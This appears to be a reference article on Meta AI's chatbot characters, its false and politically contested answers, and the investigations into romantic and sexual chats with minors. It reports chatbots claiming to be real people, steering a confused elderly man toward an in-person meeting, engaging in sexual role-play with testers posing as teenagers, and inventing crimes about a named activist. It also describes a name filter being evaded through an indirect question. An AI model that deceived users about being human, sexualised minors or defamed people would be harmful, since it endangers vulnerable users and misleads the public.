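# Meta AI: celebrity characters, political answers, chats with minors, and the investigations that followed

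## The assistant and its celebrity characters

Meta AI is the general-purpose chatbot of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It answers typed or spoken questions, drafts text and makes pictures. Meta launched a test version in the United States in September 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), the assistant was available at launch in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, could search the web through Microsoft's Bing, and would also come to Meta's smart glasses and Quest 3 headset. Meta later added it to Facebook. In April 2025 Meta released a separate Meta AI app, whose public feed of users' prompts soon caused separate problems.

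The figure usually cited for Meta AI's reach dates from May 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders that a billion people used it each month. That number is hard to interpret because the assistant sits in the search bars and chat lists of apps that people open anyway, so a monthly user may be someone who typed a single question into WhatsApp. For comparison, Meta's apps as a whole averaged 3.64 billion daily users, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

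The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. In 2023 this was a custom model that drew on Llama 2, from the Llama family that Meta developed until 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Meta makes Muse Spark 1.1 available to consumers, debuts new Facebook features* (2026) reported that Meta switched the assistant to Muse Spark 1.1 on 24 July 2026, at first on the web and in the mobile app in a limited number of markets, with WhatsApp due some weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* had announced the first Muse Spark that April. Meta released newer models to other users and products first. The model in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) went to developers and to Meta's coding tool. The one in Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* went to developers, and was due to follow in Muse, a separate product for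 adults that can send email, book travel and fill in forms as an agent. Ortutay (2026) covered Muse's launch in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*.

### How a model becomes a character

A language model has no fixed name or personality. These come mostly from a page of written instructions, called a system prompt, which the company places before the conversation and the user doesn't normally see. An invented example might read, "You are Billie, a warm older sister who gives blunt advice. Keep replies short. Use emojis." Each time the user writes something, the software gives the model these instructions, followed by the conversation so far and the new message, and the model writes a fitting reply. If the company replaces the instructions with a page about a wizard who runs a fantasy game, the same model plays the wizard instead.

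At the 2023 launch, Meta said that in addition to using instructions, it fine-tuned its models (trained them further on chosen examples) to fit its safety guidelines and programmed in guardrails around "inappropriate conversations".

Meta AI answers under the product's own name, while an AI character has its own name, face and backstory. If the instructions describe the character as a sister with a life and a past, "yes, I'm real" fits the story when a user asks whether she is a real person. The model will sometimes give that answer unless the company has trained it not to or ruled it out in the instructions.

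### Twenty-eight characters, some with famous faces

Meta launched 28 AI characters on the same day as the assistant. It said talking to them should feel like talking to "familiar people", so it had signed up athletes, musicians and influencers to "play and embody" some of them. Kendall Jenner, the model and reality television star, became Billie, a "ride-or-die companion". The rapper Snoop Dogg became Dungeon Master, who led text adventures, and the retired quarterback Tom Brady became Bru, who argued about sport. Paris Hilton played a detective called Amber. Fourteen characters had a celebrity attached at launch, and Meta promised more within weeks. Each of these had its own Instagram and Facebook profile. Among the characters, only Bru and Perry, a golfer played by the basketball player Chris Paul, had much information about the world after 2022.

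Oreskovic (2023), writing in *Fortune* on launch day, described the characters as part of a push to match the AI features of Google and Microsoft. The Information, a technology news site, reported that October that Meta was paying one unnamed star as much as $5 million over two years for about six hours of studio work. Meta had at first expected to pay more than $1 million per celebrity. The stars supplied their faces and some footage, while the model wrote the characters' conversation.

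Users had to work out for themselves who was speaking. Billie's profile showed Jenner's face, moving and smiling, above a different name, and Jenner did not write the character's replies. Some commenters on the first videos were puzzled, and others found them creepy. The promotion probably added to the confusion. Horwitz (2025) reports in the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Jenner's Facebook advertisement for the character used an AI-generated version of her likeness and the line "Let's figure it out together".

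Warnings about teenagers came before most people had tried a character. In the days before the launch, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was planning chatbot personas to attract young users. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Zuckerberg that September, urging Meta to delay such chatbots until it understood their effect on young people. Meta went ahead, and its list of characters included Dylan, a crafts expert and "companion for Gen Z".

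Meta deleted the celebrity characters in the summer of 2024, less than a year after launching them. It called them a learning experience and said it had used the lessons in its next product. Weak demand is the likelier reason, although Meta didn't cite it. Snoop Dogg's character had about 15,000 Instagram followers, according to The Information, while Snoop Dogg himself has tens of millions.

The removal was also incomplete, and several characters without a celebrity's face kept their profiles until January 2025, when users rediscovered them. One was "Liv", whose profile described a Black queer mother of two. After much ridicule, Meta deleted these accounts too and said that a bug had stopped people from blocking them. A version of Billie remained after both rounds of deletions.

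### Characters from users, voices from actors

The next product was AI Studio, which Meta opened to the US public in July 2024. It lets users build an AI character by filling in a template with a name, a picture and a description of its personality, in effect writing the character's instructions. Influencers could also use it to make a chatbot that answered followers' messages for them. By 2025 Meta's platforms offered thousands of chatbots, and Horwitz reported that users had made most of them.

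Meta returned to celebrities that September, licensing the voices of five actors (Awkwafina, Judi Dench, John Cena, Keegan-Michael Key and Kristen Bell) for spoken conversations with the Meta AI assistant. Unlike the 2023 arrangement, which gave stars' faces to fictional characters, this one gave the assistant a star's recognisable voice without a fictional character, which removed some of the confusion. It also left the actors more exposed, because whatever the assistant said now came out in their voices. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that its testers had got the assistant to engage in sexual role-play in those voices.

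AI Studio did not reliably ensure that people had consented to chatbots of themselves. In 2023 Meta had promised that AIs built to extend a creator's presence would have to be "sanctioned by them and directly controlled by the creator". On 29 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms were hosting flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez without their permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, two of them Swift "parodies". The employee's chatbots together had drawn more than ten million interactions. Reuters tested the celebrity chatbots over several weeks and found that they often claimed to be the real person and routinely made sexual advances. When asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots of adult celebrities generated realistic images of the women in lingerie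 or in the bath. A chatbot of a 16-year-old actor generated a shirtless picture of him.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the tools should not have made intimate images of famous adults or any pictures of child celebrities, and he blamed the lingerie images on Meta's failure to enforce its rules. Stone said the rules banned direct impersonation but allowed parody if the chatbot was labeled. Some of the chatbots had no label. Meta took down about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before Reuters published its story.

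The parody defence looks weak. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. California's version exempts work that turns the likeness into something new. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters he doubted these chatbots qualified, because they simply used the stars' images. That is one scholar's opinion, not a court ruling, but a chatbot that claims to be Taylor Swift and asks the user on a date does not seem to parody anything.

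### "Big sis Billie"

After the 2024 closure, a version of Billie remained on Facebook Messenger under the name "Big sis Billie". Meta had replaced Jenner's face with a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman but kept the greeting word for word: "Hey! I'm Billie, your older sister and confidante." Billie was one of the few characters on the platform that Meta, rather than an AI Studio user, had made, so Meta is responsible for its design.

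Thongbue Wongbandue, whom friends called Bue, was 76 and lived in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had worked as a chef until he had a stroke in 2017. His family said he never regained the focus needed to work in a professional kitchen. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. His main social outlet beyond his family was Facebook, where he stayed up late to message friends in Thailand.

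His family later found his conversation with the chatbot on his phone and gave the transcript, about a thousand words long, to Reuters. It is unclear how he came across the character. His first message was the single letter "T", probably a slip, and the chatbot continued the conversation. The top of the chat displayed a notice that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the character's picture, and the letters "AI" appeared in smaller type beneath the name.

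Wongbandue first addressed Billie as his sister and said she should come and visit. The chatbot asked whether he meant "a sisterly sleepover" or something more. His messages were often garbled, but they conveyed that he had had a stroke, was confused and liked her. According to Horwitz, he never expressed a wish for romantic role-play. When he wrote that he would not die before meeting her, the chatbot declared feelings "beyond just sisterly love". He tried to slow things down and suggested that they meet first. The chatbot then offered to travel to New Jersey that weekend, and he said that he could visit her instead.

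He asked several times whether she was real. The chatbot once answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where she lived, it gave a street address in New York City, an apartment number and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

On 25 March 2025 he packed a bag. Linda pointed out that he no longer knew anyone in the city. She put their daughter, Julie, on the phone, found him errands to run and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving. By Linda's account, they did persuade him to carry a tracking device in his jacket. He left for the station at 8:45 pm, jogging. About half an hour later the tracker stopped beside a car park at Rutgers University. He had fallen and injured his head and neck, and he was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse but found him brain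 dead. He died on 28 March, after the family decided to end life support. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

The transcript is strong evidence that the chatbot led him to make the trip. It turned a sisterly chat romantic, answered his talk of a visit with a plan for that weekend, claimed to be human when he asked, and gave him a destination. Without that exchange he would almost certainly not have been hurrying to a train that night. The transcript can't explain the fall, though. He was an elderly man rushing in the dark with a suitcase, and he might have fallen on the way to see a real friend. Julie Wongbandue thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. That is plausible, given how often he asked, but his judgement was already failing and nobody can check whether she is right.

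Some later accounts go further. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the intergovernmental body's database of AI incidents, calls the death "a direct consequence" of the system's outputs, though "indirect" would be more accurate. The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* says the chatbot repeatedly invited him to a specific address, but the passages Horwitz quotes contain one address, which came after Wongbandue asked for it. Neither correction does much to excuse Meta, because a company can be at fault for a product that tells a confused man it is a woman waiting for him, whether or not the company caused his fall.

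Meta declined to comment on the death or say why it let chatbots claim to be real people or start romantic conversations. About the character, the company told Horwitz only that Big sis Billie was not Jenner and did not pretend to be her, which was true but not something the family had questioned.

The behaviour appears to have been within Meta's rules rather than a malfunction. Horwitz had obtained the company's internal rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out for staff and contractors what its chatbots may say. Its more than 200 pages contained no restriction on chatbots telling users they were real or proposing to meet in person. Current and former employees said the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on keeping people engaged. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety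 restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on that either.

A clearer warning label may not help much. A New York law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Wongbandue's chat already opened with a notice, and at a thousand words it may not have lasted long enough to require a second one. He needed a truthful answer when he asked. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, now works for a nonprofit that cautions, in its guidelines for children's chatbots, against pretending to be a real person. Lee argued that the characters seem even more human when they appear among private messages, where people are used to hearing from friends.

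After questions from Reuters, Meta removed the passages in the rulebook that allowed romantic role-play with children but kept those that allowed it with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter tried Big sis Billie and got an invitation to a date at a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan.

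## False answers and claims of political bias: the Trump shooting and Robby Starbuck

Big sis Billie gave false answers about itself, and the Meta AI assistant has given false answers about public events and living people. Two episodes that began in the summer of 2024 led conservatives to accuse Meta of building a chatbot biased against them.

### The attempt on Trump's life

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump, then running for president, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. A bullet hit Trump's ear, and a spectator died. In the following weeks, people who asked Meta AI about the shooting often got a reply that it couldn't provide any information, and a few got a reply that no shooting had taken place. Conservatives called this censorship, and Trump wrote on his social network that Meta and Google were trying to rig the election.

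On 30 July, Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president for global policy, responded in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024). He denied that bias had played any part and blamed the way chatbots handle breaking news.

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called its training cut-off, and has no information about later events unless the company retrains it or supplies newer text with the question. Llama 3.1, which Meta released ten days after the shooting, had a cut-off in December 2023. A model with that training can't distinguish the Butler shooting from an imaginary one, so it may well politely tell the user that there was no shooting. Engineers call this a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact. Meta AI's web search should have helped, but Kaplan pointed out that early public discussion of the shooting was full of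 confusion and conspiracy theories, including claims that it never happened.

Meta therefore programmed the assistant to decline the subject, which explains the refusals. Kaplan conceded the company should have updated the responses sooner. He said false answers continued in "a small number of cases" but gave no figure. Rules of this kind usually depend on recognising the topic, so unexpected wording can get past them. SiliconANGLE's *Meta faces AI accuracy issues as tech industry tackles hallucinations, deepfakes* reports that the false answers emerged after Meta lifted the rule, but Kaplan's word "continued" suggests they began earlier.

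Kaplan's explanation fits both kinds of bad answer, and a company worried about spreading rumours has an obvious reason to block a topic like this one. But the explanation comes from Meta, the company accused of bias. Kaplan could have tested it against breaking news about a Democrat by saying whether Meta AI had a similar rule when Joe Biden abandoned his re-election campaign eight days after the shooting.

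A separate error in the same period, which did not involve the chatbot, made the accusations more believable. Someone had altered the famous photograph of Trump raising his fist so that the Secret Service agents around him appeared to smile. Fact-checkers correctly labelled the altered picture, but Meta's software for finding near-identical copies of labelled images matched too loosely and put the same label on the genuine one.

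### Starbuck's complaint

Robby Starbuck is a former music video director who runs online campaigns against companies' diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. His targets in the summer of 2024 included Harley-Davidson. On 5 August an X account called WilkinsHarley.Com replied to him with a screenshot from Meta AI. According to his complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), the chatbot had placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee that day and has never faced a criminal charge.

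He then tried Meta AI for the first time and got further claims that he had a misdemeanour arrest over the riot, was a white nationalist, had faced a defamation suit and had spoken at rallies held by Nick Fuentes, a far-right commentator. This account comes from one side's pleading, but Meta did not defend the answers as true.

Starbuck complained the same day, in a post that tagged Mark Zuckerberg and other executives and in a letter from his lawyer. By his count, Meta had been notified seven times by 16 August. On 9 August a Facebook support address sent what looks like a stock reply, suggesting that he contact whoever had posted the content, although Meta's own chatbot had produced it. Two weeks later, by Starbuck's account, Meta's outside lawyer said on the phone that the company had made "enhancements", that other AI tools gave similar answers, and that it considered the matter closed.

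That December the assistant told a relative of Starbuck's that photographs and videos showed him at the riot. By April 2025, when users typed his name into Meta AI's website, it only apologised that it couldn't help. Starbuck got round this by asking who had changed DEI policy at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. The assistant named him and, at his next prompt, repeated the claim that he had been at the riot. The same month its voice version told a colleague of his that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and had promoted Holocaust denial.

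Starbuck says Meta left the falsehoods in its training data. That may not be quite right, since he also says he knows of no source that made the riot claims before Meta AI did. A model can produce a false sentence it has never read. Text about a combative conservative activist has much in common with text about people who were at the Capitol, so a program that predicts likely words can place him there too. A filter that blocks a name doesn't change those learned patterns, which would explain why the question about IBM worked, and why the voice version did too if Meta had not applied the filter there.

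The voice assistant's advice that authorities should consider removing Starbuck's parental rights deserves less weight than the other statements about him, though news reports gave it much attention. He had asked whether he was fit to be around children, given what the assistant had just told him, and chatbots often build on a false premise. He did not claim damages for the advice, only for statements about the riot and his supposed criminal record that Meta AI made to other people on six occasions.

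Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware Superior Court on 29 April 2025, seeking more than $5 million, plus punitive damages, and an order to stop the company repeating the answers. Kaplan, by then Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised on X that day. The Hill's *Meta executive apologizes after conservative activist Robby Starbuck sues* quotes him calling the answers "unacceptable" and admitting that Meta's fix "didn't address the underlying problem". According to the complaint, a Meta policy executive had messaged Starbuck earlier that month asking him to help publicise the company's policy changes.

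Starbuck would have found it harder to prove harm than falsehood. The X posts he cited had about 2,320 views in total. He blamed Meta AI for lost advertising, refused insurance and a surge in death threats, but he had also made enemies that summer through national campaigns. The complaint alleges several of these causal links only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

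### Proving that a chatbot defamed someone

Defamation is a false statement of fact that injures someone's reputation. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a ruling in a later suit by Starbuck, sets out Delaware's test: the statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, reach a third party who would understand its defamatory meaning, and cause injury. A public figure must also prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has little to do with ill will.

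A newspaper reporter can testify about what she knew when she wrote a story, but nobody at Meta wrote or read the sentences about Starbuck before they appeared on a user's screen. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, explains that the company, not the AI, must have the relevant knowledge. Adams more specifically requires that the people at the company responsible for the publication have it. A complaint from the victim can supply that knowledge by informing someone there, so Starbuck's seven notices mattered more to his case than the first bad answer did.

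Another issue is whether an answer reaches a third party. Unlike a newspaper, which prints one text for all its readers, a chatbot writes a new answer for each user in private, and the person described may never hear of that answer. Starbuck could sue only over answers that other people had passed on to him.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, one of Meta's usual defences, probably fails here. It protects websites from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own software. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why the section does not cover such answers.

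Disclaimers are a more serious obstacle for plaintiffs, as a Georgia court showed in *Walters v. OpenAI* on 19 May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a link. It replied that it couldn't open links. When he kept trying, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, stood accused of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within ninety minutes that this was false. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) goes through the court's reasons for rejecting Walters's claim:

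- Given the warnings, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact.
- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice.
- He admitted that the answer had done him no damage.

Walters had argued that releasing a model known to hallucinate was negligent. The court replied that this standard would make a developer liable for every error, no matter how careful the developer had been.

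Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, seems right to think that Walters's suit against OpenAI was so weak that other courts can learn little from it. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, whereas Starbuck asked Meta repeatedly, claimed real losses, and first heard the riot story from someone who was repeating it as true. Meta's lawyer pointed to its disclaimer, and the company's Content Risk Standards even let chatbots write some false text if they labelled it untrue. But a general warning that answers may be wrong is a weak defence for a particular error that the company already knows about.

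Starbuck has since made that argument against Google. He sued in October 2025, in the same Delaware court, over 22 answers from Google's AI tools that included invented accusations of rape and an invented shooting. On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. Starbuck had sent Google's legal department two letters before the 22 answers appeared, and the judge held that the letters might show that responsible people knew of the problem and did nothing. *Walters* did not control the outcome, because that court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, while Google's disclaimers were not yet in evidence.

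The standard was low, because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim is possible, and Google had agreed to assume for the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Adams even accepted as possible two "admissions" by Google's chatbot, that it had given falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had engineered it to damage people its executives disliked. Chatbots have no general ability to report such things about themselves, so both are probably hallucinations too. Starbuck's complaint against Meta was stronger on this point because it gave dates and recipients, although it also cited Meta AI's opinion on whether Meta had acted with malice.

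A business that can document its losses has an easier case. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, wants more than $100 million from Google over an AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results. The summary described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general, and customers cancelled contracts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026.

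A Munich court has already gone further. On 28 May 2026, it held Google directly liable for an AI Overview that wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The ruling was an interim injunction under German law, and So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal.

American law may take longer to become clear. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counted only nine such claims in US courts by June 2026. Nina Brown, a media-law scholar at Syracuse University, told Deccan Herald (*Who pays when AI is wrong?*) that companies would settle any case where they looked vulnerable, because one verdict could bring many more cases.

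### The settlement with Meta

Meta settled with Starbuck on 8 August 2025, before any court decided whether it had defamed him. The agreement made him a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team on political bias and hallucinations, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. Meta and Starbuck's joint statement credited the company with "tremendous strides" on both issues and contained no admission of liability.

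Meta would not discuss financial terms or say whether it was paying Starbuck for his advice or had other advisers of this kind, Duffy reported in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. Starbuck also declined to answer when CNBC asked him about payment.

LGBTQ+ advocacy groups widely criticised the appointment, according to Attitude. Starbuck's campaigns had attacked companies for their DEI programmes and their support for Pride marches. Duffy placed the deal in the context of Meta's other moves to the right that year, including the end of its fact-checking partnerships, and of a July order in which Trump barred the federal government from buying AI with a "partisan bias". Starbuck said he wanted to protect Americans of all political views from biased AI. Meta had already acknowledged a problem in its April 2025 post on Llama 4, which said that leading language models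 had historically leaned left because of the text available on the internet.

Starbuck was well placed to tell Meta how badly it had handled his complaint about its chatbot's false statements, but measuring political slant takes a different skill. He also described himself to Fox as "a voice for conservatives", which is a legitimate role but makes him an odd choice as the only publicly named adviser on neutrality.

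### Do Meta's models lean left?

The settlement covered hallucination and political bias together, but a false answer about a conservative is only weak evidence of bias, because chatbots also invent misconduct by people and firms with no evident politics. One such firm, Wolf River, sells solar panels. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts the case of Jeffery Battle, a technologist who sued Microsoft after Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle.

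To show political bias, a tester would have to ask the same questions about many activists on each side and compare the errors. If the model falsely placed conservatives at the Capitol riot far more often than it invented arrests of progressives at left-wing protests, that would be bias, even if nobody had intended it. Neither Starbuck's screenshots nor the answers about the Trump shooting show how often the model makes comparable errors about progressives.

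When Meta released Llama 4, it said that the model refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and that refusals which treated two sides unequally were below 1%. It also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a "strong political lean" at half the rate of Llama 3.3, a rate comparable to that of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. These figures are hard to check because Meta did not release the questions, its definition of a strong lean, or the rate of such answers for either model. Outsiders can download Llama 4 and run their own tests, but they cannot repeat Meta's test.

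In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers to 30 political questions from 24 models, including Meta's. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. This finding supports Meta's admission about the industry. But the study measured perceived slant, and readers can see an accurate answer as slanted when the facts favour one side.

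Anthropic, a rival developer, tested six models in November 2025 with paired requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and another to argue for the Republican alternative. Llama 4 gave equally helpful answers to 66% of the pairs, while the other five models scored between 89% and 97%. Llama 4 also refused about 9% of requests, well above the figure Meta had given, although the two companies asked different questions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the ranking and used its own model as the judge, but it published its method and prompts, so others can repeat the test. The score shows that Llama 4 treated the two sides unevenly, but not which side it treated worse.

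All of these results predate the assistant's move to Muse Spark, so they can't show how the newer model treats either side.

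## Romantic chats with minors: the rules, the investigations and the New Mexico order

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal published the results of several months of tests. Its reporters, posing as people of different ages, had held hundreds of conversations with the Meta AI assistant and with AI characters that users had built in AI Studio. The assistant and many of the characters engaged in sexual role-play with testers who said they were minors, and sometimes steered the conversation that way themselves. In one exchange the assistant, using the voice Meta had licensed from John Cena, took part in a sexual scenario with a tester who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. In another it described police arresting an adult celebrity over a 17-year-old fan. The model could therefore reproduce the law on the subject, but its training and instructions did not reliably prevent such role-play.

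Meta called the tests manipulative and said the uses they described were so "manufactured" as to be hypothetical. The objection is partly fair, because testers who try to provoke a chatbot can show what it will do, but not how often it does so with ordinary teenagers. Meta estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over a 30-day period, but that percentage is hard to interpret without the total number of responses. If teenagers received 100 million responses in that period, 20,000 would have been sexual. The estimate also depends on Meta's definition of sexual content, and a flirtatious chat that never became explicit might not have counted.

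After the Journal shared its findings, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using the assistant for sexual role-play and restricted explicit conversation in the celebrity voices. The role-play block would not have applied to a child who had registered as an adult by giving a false date of birth.

### What the rulebook allowed

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's rules had permitted some romantic conversation with children. It had obtained the rulebook, called the Content Risk Standards, which also did not stop chatbots from telling users they were real people. According to the Reuters report, which appears in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was authentic.

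The Standards gave guidance largely through sample replies marked acceptable or unacceptable. Companies train chatbots partly on contractors' ratings of their replies, which makes the models more likely to write the kind of reply that was rated highly. A contractor following the Standards would have no reason to mark down a reply marked acceptable. Under the Standards, acceptable replies weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", but a model trained on these ratings could still learn to produce them.

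The rules let a chatbot have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and describe a child as attractive. One approved example was an adoring reply to an eight-year-old about the child's body. The rules still barred replies that described a child under 13 as sexually desirable. This limit was strange because contractors had to distinguish admiration of a young child's body from desire for it, and because it did not protect teenagers aged 13 to 17 from the same kind of reply.

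Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that such conversations should never have been allowed. He called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said banned content that sexualises children and sexual role-play between adults and minors. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Staff and contractors were supposed to follow the Standards when they built and trained the chatbots, though Meta may well have had a stricter policy elsewhere. Three departments and an ethicist had approved the Standards, so the document is hard to dismiss as a mistake.

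Meta removed the passages on romance with children but did not revise others that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to provide the new version. The original Standards also let the assistant write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, despite a general ban on hate speech, and produce pictures of adults being punched or kicked. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it itself. Meta had long written rules for other people's posts, and the Standards read as if some of the permissiveness of those rules had carried over to what its own software would write to a child.

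### What the investigators asked

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg the next day. His letter, published in *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), announced an inquiry into whether Meta's AI products enabled exploitation, deception or other criminal harm to children, and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He gave Meta until 19 September 2025 to hand over every draft of the Standards, its safety reviews and incident logs, its methods for blocking romantic chats when a user's age was unknown, and the names of the people who had decided to change the rules.

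Hawley held a hearing on chatbots that September, where parents described what had happened to children who used other companies' products. In October he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The bill was the most visible result of his inquiry, and it concerns the whole industry. The questions of who at Meta approved the rules and how long they applied were examined more fully in public in New Mexico.

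On 18 August, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into whether Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI, a rival maker of chatbot characters, had deceptively marketed themselves as mental-health tools. His office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) accuses such chatbots of impersonating licensed professionals, inventing qualifications and promising privacy. Paxton could prove this without showing that a chatbot had flirted with a child, but he would need evidence about what the characters claimed to be and how Meta presented them.

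On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Meta, its subsidiary Instagram and five other companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to provide information for a study. It can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies made money from users' attention, how they designed and approved characters, how they tested for harm to children before and after release, how they enforced age limits, and what they did with the contents of conversations.

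Studies like this are slow. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. These studies usually end in recommendations, although the agency can open a case if the answers suggest a company broke the law. Meta's own changes mattered sooner for parents in 2025.

### Meta's changes for teenagers

At the end of August 2025, Meta said it was retraining its chatbots to avoid discussing self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or having potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. The chatbots would direct them to expert help instead. Meta also limited teenagers to a smaller group of AI characters, meant for education and creative work. It described these measures as temporary while it prepared longer-lasting ones.

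In October Meta announced parental controls, to arrive in early 2026. Parents would be able to switch off their teenager's private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics of conversation. They would not be able to switch off the Meta AI assistant, even though the Journal had got sexual role-play from it as well as from the characters. Meta said the assistant would remain available with protections suited to the user's age.

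On 23 January 2026, ten days before its trial in New Mexico began, Meta went further and said that in the coming weeks it would stop teenagers everywhere from using AI characters until a new version was ready. The pause covered people who had given a teenager's date of birth and people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software judged to be teenagers. Teenagers could still use the assistant. Meta promised that the new version would have parental controls but set no release date.

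Each step was stricter than the last, and the pause dealt with the characters more thoroughly than any parental setting could, because it didn't depend on a parent finding the setting. But Meta had imposed the pause on itself and could lift it at any time, while New Mexico wanted a rule that Meta could not change alone.

### The evidence in New Mexico

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023, less than three months after Meta AI launched. The suit mainly concerned the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram and what Meta had told the public about it. Chatbots became part of the case later, as the state obtained internal messages.

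Reuters reported on some of Meta's internal messages in January 2026. Two years earlier, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, had written that he did not think it advisable or defensible to make and market romantic AI characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that adults should not be able to create such characters, because it sexualised minors. Both warnings were about adults role-playing with a fictional child, but other messages concerned real teenagers. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for a parental control to turn the chatbots off, and that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta announced such a control 19 months later.

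The messages about Zuckerberg himself are less one-sided. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted Meta to present its approach as one of choice and non-censorship, thought the proposed rules were too restrictive, and favoured letting adults have racier conversations. But according to another message from that month, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said even the documents it had picked showed Zuckerberg giving those two directions.

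Stone is right about that, and the state's broadest suggestion, that Zuckerberg simply overrode his safety staff, fits the evidence poorly. But the directions were narrow. A ban on "explicit" conversation for "younger" teenagers does not rule out romantic conversation with teenagers of any age, or explicit conversation with older ones. The Content Risk Standards later allowed romance with children too. The notes are also other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg thought, so their accuracy depends a good deal on how carefully an employee was listening.

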